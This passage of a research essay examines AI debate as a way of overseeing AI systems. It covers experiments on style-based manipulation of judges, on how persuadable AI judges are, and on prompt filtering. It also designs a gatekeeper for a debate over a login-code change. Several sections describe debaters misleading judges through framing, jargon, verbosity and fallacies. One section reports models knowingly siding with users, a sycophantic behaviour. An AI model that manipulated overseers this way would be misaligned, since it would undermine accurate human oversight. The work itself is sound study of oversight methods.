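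The researchers wrote one plain debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in each of four styles meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment, making two versions for each style and side. This gives 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. In half the stories, the side that spoke first accused the real culprit.

They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 who failed a comprehension check or read too quickly. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The researchers fitted this model:

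log-odds of choosing the first speaker's suspect = α + βX

X is 1 if the first speaker's side used the manipulated style, −1 if the second speaker's side did, and 0 for a plain debate. A positive β means the manipulation helped the side that used it.

Participants chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when that speaker's side was manipulated, and 50% of the time when the other side was. The reported shift of 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002) is half the model's estimate of the gap between the two conditions.

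| Style | What changed | Shift toward the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Where information from earlier in the debate appeared | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | The side used flawed reasoning, such as a hasty generalization | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | The wording was technical or legalistic | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | The speeches were longer and gave an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
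| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, even before the researchers corrected for testing four of them. The experiment supports the claim that presentation matters but can't show which style matters most.

The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. Six language models read each manipulated debate and the plain version. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. They rewrote the others until they passed. Unscreened manipulations would probably shift people less. But training also favors whatever wins, so the selected debates may be a fair guide to what a trained debater would produce.

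A gatekeeper that checked only facts would have let these debates through, because their debaters were already confined to the story. To catch the problems in them, it would also need rules about form. A word limit would control length, and a model could rewrite jargon in plain language. Fallacies are harder to screen out, because removing bad reasoning means deciding part of the dispute. The verbose debates are also an imperfect test of form alone, since the extra reason in them was new content.

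About 30% of the participants who saw a manipulated debate could later say which side it favored. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to say the debate favored it.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order never changed within a story, so speaking order may not explain the gap. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

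Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many permitted ways to win, even if every statement is accurate and the verdict is correct. It can choose which true claims to make, how to frame them and what order to present them in. Those choices can shape what the judge comes to believe about matters other than the question being debated. A gatekeeper that rules on statements one at a time could approve all of them and miss their combined effect.

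### Human and AI judges

People did better than GPT-4-Turbo at judging debates about the hidden stories. Results from later experiments are less consistent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate.

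The researchers recruited human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing a single expert left it at about 50%. AI judges read the same kind of debates. Some used their own beliefs, and the researchers gave others a true or false belief in the prompt.

| AI judge | Accuracy before and after, own beliefs | Accuracy before and after, assigned beliefs |
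|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90%* | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60%* |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Three of the five models improved significantly in one condition or the other, so the title is too strong. Smaller models did worse. Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48% after reading the debates.

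The comparison with people is also uneven. The human judges began at 41% and had plenty of room to improve, while the AI judges in the table began at 85% or higher when they used their own beliefs. Assigning them beliefs lowers this to about 50%, but a model that keeps a false belief after the debate may be following its prompt. The debaters didn't know what the judges believed, so they couldn't tailor their arguments, but in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, both debaters could see the judge's current estimate.

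Group discussion did not make judges more accurate, although some mock-jury research suggests that it helps jurors set evidence aside. People who discussed a debate in groups were right 62% of the time afterward, compared with 63% just before. AI judges that had to reach a consensus became less accurate.

An AI judge may benefit from debate only if it checks what the debaters tell it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly.

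Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with the AI judge hearing only from the model that gave the answer. It made no significant difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims for itself. Neither was true of the other two.

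In one of the unsuccessful pairings, when there was no critic, the AI judge worked out the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%, and it began to summarize what the critic said without checking it. Adding a critic can therefore make a fact-finder less careful. The researchers had only five pairings, so they treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

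A debater's skill can also decide the verdict. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI judges (some of them the same model with different settings) decided the cases. The advocates argued each side at random, so each should win about half the time if their skill doesn't matter. For any two advocates, the researchers measured

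persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the number of wins for each and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, the result is 0.25.

Every AI judge was persuadable. Depending on the judge, the strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time. The gap was similar when the advocates received a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case, so the weaker advocates did not lose only because they had missed the main points.

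These cases have no agreed right answer, and a better argument ought to win sometimes, so a high score is not necessarily a fault. A low score could come from an AI judge that seems hard to persuade only because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Debates between AI systems can avoid part of the problem by using copies of one model on both sides, as Michael and colleagues suggest. This makes the debaters equally skilled, but a skilled debater can still make a weak case look strong.

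### Rebuttal as an alternative to exclusion

The main objection to a gatekeeper is that the opposing debater can deal with misleading statements better. The opponent may know the subject as well as the debater who made the statement, and it loses if the statement goes unanswered, while a gatekeeper may lack both the knowledge and the motive to catch it.

The objection is most convincing when the problem is missing evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies with human experts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest expert. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the figure was 74%. A gatekeeper can remove a misleading quotation, but it can't supply the passage that contradicts it unless it also has access to the story. An opponent can quote that passage, or supply the rest of a sentence that was cut to "the ship was safe."

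A mistaken rebuttal may also do less damage than a mistaken exclusion, because the judge still sees the evidence and can reject the rebuttal.

When judges reach the wrong verdict in a debate, the honest side has often failed to present important evidence and has sometimes failed to answer the other side. Michael and colleagues found the first failure in 46% of mistaken verdicts and the second in 21%, while Khan and colleagues found them in 67% and 26%. Better debaters should make fewer of these mistakes, and Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But dishonest debaters improve too, and experiments with models trained to be honest may not show how effective a determined liar could be.

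A rebuttal also has to arrive before the judge decides. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The penalty encouraged judges to stop once they expected to learn little more. In a quarter of the mistaken debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could respond to the other's opening statement. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round.

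Additional rounds of debate don't necessarily help. Elasky and colleagues removed all later rebuttals and found no measurable change in the AI judge's performance. In the three pairings where debate worked, the judge reached the same verdict in the short and long versions 94% to 99% of the time. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds.

These results support having an opponent, because the entire gain came from the critic's first statement, which is already a reply to the proposed answer. They give less support to the hope that a long exchange will expose whatever misled the judge at the start. Elasky and colleagues measured only the verdicts, so later rebuttals might still help train the debaters.

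In the Brown experiment, the manipulated side gained even with an opponent present, which shows that an opposing case is not enough to cancel the effect of style. The experiment did not test whether a direct rebuttal would do so, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the plain debate. The opponent was therefore answering the original speeches, which the participants never saw, and had no chance to point out a fallacy or complain about jargon in the rewritten ones.

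Whether rebuttal or exclusion works better probably depends on the item. An opponent is well placed to correct a true statement that misleads by omission. A gatekeeper is better when a simple check settles the matter, as with an invented quotation, or when there is no claim to answer. For example, a debater can't refute the length of a speech or an earlier score in the prompt, and drawing attention to the score might make it more influential, just as evidence seems to influence jurors more when lawyers object to it.

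In court, the opposing lawyer notices a problem with the evidence and objects, and the trial judge rules on the objection. A debater could likewise send its objection to a gatekeeper before the final judge reads the disputed argument, which would give the gatekeeper some of the knowledge it lacks. But debaters would also have a reason to object to sound evidence that hurts their case, so the gatekeeper would still have to decide which objections are good.

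None of these experiments directly compares rebuttal with exclusion. To do so, researchers could take a debate with one misleading item and show it to some judges unchanged, to others with the opponent's reply added, and to the rest with the item deleted. If judges who saw the reply reached the correct verdict as often as judges who never saw the item, a gatekeeper would add little for items of that kind.

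## Systems that screen information before the decision

Fingerprint examiners decide whether two prints came from the same finger. They don't need to know whether the suspect has confessed, but they sometimes hear about it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which researchers led examiners to believe that a suspect had either confessed or provided a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found the influence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

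Some laboratories have responded by giving one person the case file and another the evidence to examine. In these laboratories, as in a courtroom, a gatekeeper withholds information from a fact-finder.

### Keeping context from forensic examiners

A forensic laboratory's case manager reads the whole file, talks to the police and passes on only what the examiner needs. According to *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), an examiner comparing fingerprints needs only the ridge detail, the surface that carried the print and the technique used to lift it. Yet more than 40% of formal requests for such comparisons mention the suspect's criminal history. Dror also recommends that examiners not compare prints they collected themselves at the crime scene. Like Wistrich and colleagues, Dror recommends that one judge rule on admissibility and another decide the case.

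Some information is both necessary and biasing. An examiner has to see the suspect's print to make the comparison, but someone who sees it first may then find its features in a smudge from the crime scene. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone, and records its features and a level of confidence.
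2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. From that point on, the procedure restricts how far the examiner may change the original notes.

An expanded version covers other information that an expert needs. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns these criteria into a worksheet for casework. An AI gatekeeper's log could use the same three criteria as headings.

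Sequential unmasking may not work as well on AI judges as on people. When Bessis and colleagues asked language models for an interim rating partway through a case, the order of the evidence affected the final rating more than when they didn't ask for one. A developer could avoid this by giving each stage to a fresh copy of the model.

Defenders of giving examiners context about a case argue that it makes them more accurate. A confession, for example, is some evidence that the prints will match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports a reply by William Thompson, who modeled what happens when information irrelevant to their task leads examiners to lower their threshold for a match. In his model, lowering it even slightly can greatly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

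Dror adds that a court may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds of guilt from the other evidence are 1:10, an eyewitness has a likelihood ratio of 5 and a DNA result has a ratio of 4. Together they raise the odds to 2:1, a probability of 0.67. If the DNA analyst knew about the eyewitness and so reported a result five times as strong, the jury would count the eyewitness twice and reach odds of 10:1, a probability of 0.91. The risk of double counting is a good reason to keep true and relevant information from an examiner, since the jury will hear it anyway, but a weaker reason to keep it from the final fact-finder, because nobody will weigh it afterward.

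A second examiner's check has a similar problem. Dror argues that if the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion, the check may only repeat the error. In April 2024 an Oregon court refused to let prosecutors tell a jury that a second firearms examiner had verified a result, because that examiner already knew the first result.

A Houston laboratory tried checks in which the second examiner did not know the first examiner's conclusion. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40 firearms cases and settled every disagreement by discussion. The figures show that independent checks can turn up disagreements, but not how many an ordinary check would have missed. The discussions weren't blind, so one examiner may simply have persuaded the other.

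Researchers have measured the harm from context more thoroughly than the benefit of removing it. One reason is that few laboratories have tried to remove it. Very few have successfully adopted significant countermeasures, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Forensic Sciences Publishes Scientific Article on Mitigating Bias* (2025), which describes a pilot project in Costa Rica. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science*, a South Australian laboratory's assessment of the risk in its own work, recommends measures that are simple, cheap and don't slow the work, and argues that going further would have limited benefit.

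### Language models that filter the prompt

Developers can measure the benefit more easily for language models, because they can compare a filtered prompt with one that never contained the unwanted material. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) made this comparison in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, using LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an older open-weight model. In one example, the user asked which American actor also plays in the band Dogstar and added, "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." The model agreed that it was Depp. When it first rewrote the prompt without the user's opinion and then answered the new version, it correctly named Keanu Reeves.

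In symbols, a model normally produces an answer y from a prompt x. System 2 Attention adds a step:

x′ ~ S2A(x), then y ~ LLM(x′)

The same model does both steps, but in the second it receives only the rewritten prompt x′. The table gives results for 200 factual questions with an opinion added.

| What the model read before answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
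| The same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Rewritten question, with the original still visible | 74.5% |
| Rewritten question only | 80.3% |
| Question that never contained an opinion | 82.0% |

The instruction recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy, and rewriting recovered about nine-tenths. Leaving the original prompt beside the rewritten one lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points, even though the model had already identified what to ignore. This strongly supports withholding that material, at least with a model of that generation.

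However, the averages depend on how often the users were wrong, and two of the three kinds of comment pointed away from the correct answer. When the user suggested the correct answer, the model did better with the opinion than without it, and filtering removed that advantage. A gatekeeper that removed the opinions of well-informed users could therefore lower accuracy.

Filtering can also remove more than it should. Weston and Sukhbaatar asked the model to comment on short arguments, with or without a remark such as "I like this argument" in the prompt. GPT-4 rated the comments for objectivity, from 0 to 5. The score was 2.23 with the remark, 3.0 without it, and 3.82 after the prompt was rewritten to remove it. Rewritten prompts probably did better than those that never contained the remark because the rewriting also toned down the arguments. That may be welcome in a neutral summary, but in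 a debate the fact-finder has to judge those arguments.

More recent work sends the filtered prompt to a separate copy of the model. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts, then compared the answers with those for a version that mentioned neither. The table shows the average difference in the log-odds of answering yes.

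| Prompt that includes race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Told to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Also shown a redacted version and told to use only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those of a model that never saw the information. The instructions reduced some differences between groups, but they often changed how readily a model said yes overall. Telling the models to ignore race and gender made both more inclined to say yes than when that information was hidden. Also showing them the redacted version pushed GPT-4.1 toward yes and Qwen toward no. The comparison prompt contained no instruction, so part of the gap may come from the instruction's wording rather than a failure to disregard the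 information. The warning about prior scores also made GPT-4.1 more generous when the prompt contained no score.

Christian and Mazor then let each model send a question to a fresh copy of itself. When the researchers supplied a properly redacted question and the copy's answer, both models mostly adopted that answer. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than when they had no instruction, and no longer significantly favored any group.

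The models were worse at running the process themselves. They consulted a copy in only 24% to 30% of cases when told to ignore race and gender. GPT-4.1's requests never stated the person's race or gender, but a third of them contained a gendered pronoun, as did 78% of Qwen's. Sometimes a model left out the question. A developer should therefore make the filtering step compulsory and check its output.

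The model that has seen all the information shouldn't make the final decision either. In another experiment, users described a dispute and asked the model to choose between them and the other person. GPT-4.1 accepted its blinded copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favored the user, but 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model sometimes knowingly took the user's side. A pipeline can avoid this by making the blinded copy's verdict final.

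*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a way to correct bias in an AI judge without withholding information from it. A critic, which can be the same model, writes an analysis of possible bias in the judge's decision. The judge then reads the analysis and its earlier decision and decides again. This approach can't lose evidence, but the judge still sees the biasing material, and its earlier decision can anchor the new one.

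### A debate about a code change

Suppose a company uses two AI debaters to decide whether a change to its login code is safe. Debater A argues that it is, and Debater B argues that it isn't. The fact-finder is a language model that estimates the probability that the change introduces a serious security flaw. The debate would run as follows:

1. The debaters send their statements and evidence to the gatekeeper, not to the fact-finder.
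2. A program applies the fixed rules and checks whatever it can look up.
3. A language model rules on what remains.
4. The debaters may appeal to a human reviewer.
5. A fact-finder that has seen none of this receives the admitted material in a fresh prompt and decides.

The file contains five items that need a ruling.

| Item | Who rules | Test | What the fact-finder receives | What the log records |
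|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test log from A | Program | Does it match the test server's copy for this version of the code? | The server's full log, including failed and skipped tests | The code version and any changes in A's copy |
| B's unverified quotation from a software manual | Program, then model | Do the words appear in the manual, and does the surrounding passage change their meaning? | The full passage if the program finds it, otherwise B's claim without the quotation | The search, its result and the original quotation |
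| Author's identity | Program, by fixed rule | Does the dispute concern the code itself, and not who had permission to change it? | "The author" in place of the name | Every name, address and pronoun replaced |
| Earlier grader's score | Program, by fixed rule | Is this a score, an attempt number or a note about revision? | Nothing | The score and any reasons given for it |
| Author's appeal to urgency | Model | Does any part bear on whether the code is safe? | Facts about the code, without the pressure to hurry | The original note, the edited version and the reason |

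The test log is the easiest item because the program can get it from the server instead of trusting A. The fact-finder still has to decide how much the log proves. A thousand successful tests prove little if none included a login attempt with an empty password.

The quotation is harder, because failing to verify it doesn't prove it false. If the program has the manual and the words aren't there, the fact-finder should learn that B misquoted it. If the program can't find the manual, the quotation may still be genuine. B may then make the same claim in its own words, but without invoking the manual's authority. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) provides tests for 12 kinds of bias, including authority bias.

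The author's identity is some evidence of the code's quality, since a newcomer might make more mistakes than the engineer who wrote the original code. But the fact-finder can examine the code directly, which is better evidence than a name. If someone may have stolen the author's account, the identity becomes important, and the gatekeeper can send it to a separate security reviewer who doesn't judge the debate.

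The gatekeeper can keep the earlier score sealed until the fact-finder has decided, and then compare it with the decision. A large disagreement would trigger another review, much as it does in the Houston laboratory's blind checks. If the earlier grader complained about a missing test, the gatekeeper can pass that complaint to both debaters, who can argue about it without mentioning the score.

The author's note reads: "Customers are locked out and we need this live tonight. I turned off the limit on failed logins so the tests would finish." The gatekeeper should send the first sentence to whoever schedules the release. The second may decide the debate, because without the limit an attacker can guess passwords indefinitely. Deleting the whole note as an appeal to urgency would hide that flaw.

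### Fixed rules or case-by-case balancing

The rules for names and scores are fixed, so developers can test them in advance and debaters can learn them. But fixed rules will sometimes exclude something useful. The alternative is to weigh each item's value against its risk of prejudice, as Rule 403 does. This handles unusual items better, but the gatekeeper has to predict how the fact-finder will react.

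*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) tested how well language models make such forecasts about people. About 1,200 mock jurors read a case adapted from *Bruton*, in which George had confessed to a robbery and was on trial with William. Each participant read one of four versions of the confession, which named William, implicated him indirectly, replaced his name with a blank, or replaced it with "the other person." Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find William guilty.

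The researchers then gave three models each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked them to answer as that person would.

| Source of the ratings | Average size of error | Average error, with direction |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

The human baseline is the average distance between a participant's rating and the human mean. Someone who gave that mean as the answer every time would therefore have beaten all three models.

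A gatekeeper mostly needs to predict the average reaction, not each individual's, so the last column is more relevant. GPT-4.1 looks good by this measure, but overestimates for one confession can cancel underestimates for another, and a gatekeeper has to rule on one confession at a time.

Claude's error varied widely between items. Harrington and Stillwell averaged the ratings by education level. For the two confessions that replaced William's name, the human averages ranged from 5.8 to 6.8, while Claude's ranged from 1.7 to 2.0. For the other two, the human averages ranged from 5.2 to 6.1 and Claude's from 5.3 to 5.9. A gatekeeper that relied on Claude would have judged the second pair roughly correctly but admitted the first pair as nearly harmless.

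All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may forecast better. Harrington and Stillwell also trained a small open-weight model on the participants' answers and report that its predictions came much closer to those answers. They had not yet set aside any answers to test it on, so some of the improvement may come from memorization. They plan to expand the data to more than 5,000 responses, which gives an idea of how much data it takes to forecast human reactions to just four versions of one confession.

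If the fact-finder is a language model, developers can run it to see how an item affects the verdict instead of predicting the effect. In the code debate, this would take six runs, one with all five items and one with each item removed. Testing every combination would take 32. But a change in the verdict doesn't prove that an item is prejudicial, because some items, such as a failed test, should change it. To tell good influence from bad, developers need old code changes now known to be safe or unsafe. If they find that a certain kind of item regularly causes mistakes, they can exclude it by a fixed rule instead of repeating the balancing in every debate.

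### A program, a model or a human

A program is the best choice when the boundary between permitted and forbidden information is clear. In the role-play experiments, a program that filtered the scene stopped the leaks and kept more of the permitted information than models did. The program in the code debate can delete a score field, but it can't identify which half of the author's note is about security.

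A model can read the note, but it may rewrite the evidence badly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* describes this risk in building test data. Changes meant to be superficial can alter an answer's meaning or even reverse which of two answers is better, so a separate model checks the rewritten pairs. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off a long text when copying it. A gatekeeper model should therefore mark passages for deletion and let a program delete them, leaving the rest unchanged. This would also take less compute, because the model wouldn't have to copy everything it admits.

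A human gatekeeper can use knowledge about the company that isn't in the file. Prejudicial material that influences the gatekeeper also matters less, because the gatekeeper doesn't decide the debate. But training may involve thousands of debates, so people can realistically hear only appeals and check a sample of the other rulings.

### Telling the fact-finder about a removal

A fact-finder who notices a gap may guess what was in it. The mock jurors found the confessions without William's name highly incriminating, presumably because he was the only other person on trial. The researchers asked Claude to imitate jurors, so its low ratings don't prove that it would ignore a gap when deciding a case itself.

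Silent removal avoids drawing attention to the gap, but it can leave the debate hard to follow. If A answers a quotation that the gatekeeper has removed, the fact-finder sees the reply without the quotation, so the gatekeeper would have to edit the reply as well.

A standing notice is probably the best compromise. Every fact-finder would read that the gatekeeper may have removed material under the rules, whether or not it had. Because the notice would be the same in every debate, it would reveal nothing about a particular one. The exception is an invented quotation, which should get its own notice. Developers could test both notices by adding them to debates where nothing has been removed.

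### Appealing a ruling

The debater that loses a ruling can send a short objection to the human reviewer, who sees the item, the rule and the gatekeeper's reason. The other debater can reply. None of this reaches the fact-finder unless the reviewer admits the item.

A debater trained to win will appeal every ruling if there is no penalty for losing an appeal. Developers could allow each side only two appeals, or reduce its reward for unsuccessful ones. But if the penalty is too high, a debater may give up a good appeal.

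Developers can also hear an appeal after the verdict by running a new copy of the fact-finder with the excluded item restored. If the verdict stays the same, the ruling probably didn't matter, and if it changes, a person can investigate. Courts have to guess whether a mistake affected the jury, but a company can check by running the fact-finder a few more times. The procedure doesn't show which verdict is right, and it appears to be untested.

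### Excluding decisive evidence

A gatekeeper can do the most damage by removing the one item that would have settled the question. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), AI judges decided whether prompts and responses were safe. Completely irrelevant information hardly affected most of them, while relevant context consistently helped on one of the two datasets and made no significant difference on the other. Removing material merely because it is irrelevant may therefore bring too little benefit to justify the risk, though scores and opinions are different because they point toward a particular verdict.

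A gatekeeper with a narrow task may also overlook something important. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. A model told only to find appeals to urgency might miss the sentence about failed logins.

The best available remedy is to have another model read everything the gatekeeper removed and judge whether any of it is relevant to the code's safety. This adds one model call to each debate. Developers should also plant decisive evidence in some test debates, without telling the gatekeeper which ones, and count how often the gatekeeper removes it. This gives one of the error rates needed to calculate whether screening is worthwhile.

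The Houston laboratory similarly mixes invented cases with real ones. Supplies were expensive at first, but preparing the samples each year cost very little compared with traditional open tests, except in toxicology. Planted code changes need no laboratory supplies, though skilled people would have to write or check them. Neither the second reading nor the planted evidence appears to have been tested on an AI gatekeeper for debates.

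### Sharing the fact-finder's errors

If the gatekeeper and the fact-finder are copies of one model, both may misread the manual in the same way. The gatekeeper would then admit a misleading passage and the fact-finder would believe it. Suppose each misreads 10% of such passages. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of the time, but if they misread the same passages, both will be wrong 10% of the time and the gatekeeper will exclude none of the passages that mislead the fact-finder.

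Using one model to both screen information and make the decision is less of a problem when screening only requires recognizing a type of information. This worked for Weston and Sukhbaatar because the model could identify an opinion without determining whether it was correct. The approach becomes risky when the model must decide whether an argument is misleading.

The obvious remedy is to use models from different developers. The company then has to pay for and maintain two models, and they may still share mistakes because they learned from similar text. The company should test both on the same misleading passages and count how often they fail together. A program that looks up the quotation is better still, because its errors are mostly unrelated to the fact-finder's. Researchers have used separate models to check rewritten text, but no one seems to have tested whether a different model makes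 a better gatekeeper in a debate.

### Deciding the case in advance

Suppose B's whole case depends on the quotation from the manual. If the gatekeeper excludes it because B has misunderstood the code, the fact-finder will hear only A's side. The gatekeeper will then have decided the debate, possibly with less care than the fact-finder would have taken.

Developers can limit this power with a closed list of reasons for exclusion. An item might be inadmissible because it is a score, a false quotation or a personal detail, but never because it is wrong or unconvincing. Some bad arguments will then be admitted, and the opponent will have to answer them. The gatekeeper should also send a ruling to a human if it would leave one side with no evidence on a disputed point. These reviews take human time, and a debater could abuse the rule by resting its whole case on a single doubtful item.

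Hiding which debater offered an item might reduce favoritism. Christian and Mazor similarly replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters. In the code debate, however, a warning from the manual so plainly helps B that a neutral label would do little to hide who offered it.

These limits also appear untested. A company could test them by restoring the excluded items in a random sample of finished debates and running the fact-finder again. If one verdict in 50 changes, the gatekeeper seldom decides the outcome, but if one in three changes, its rulings matter almost as much as the debate. The company would then need to find out which set of verdicts is more accurate before relying on either.
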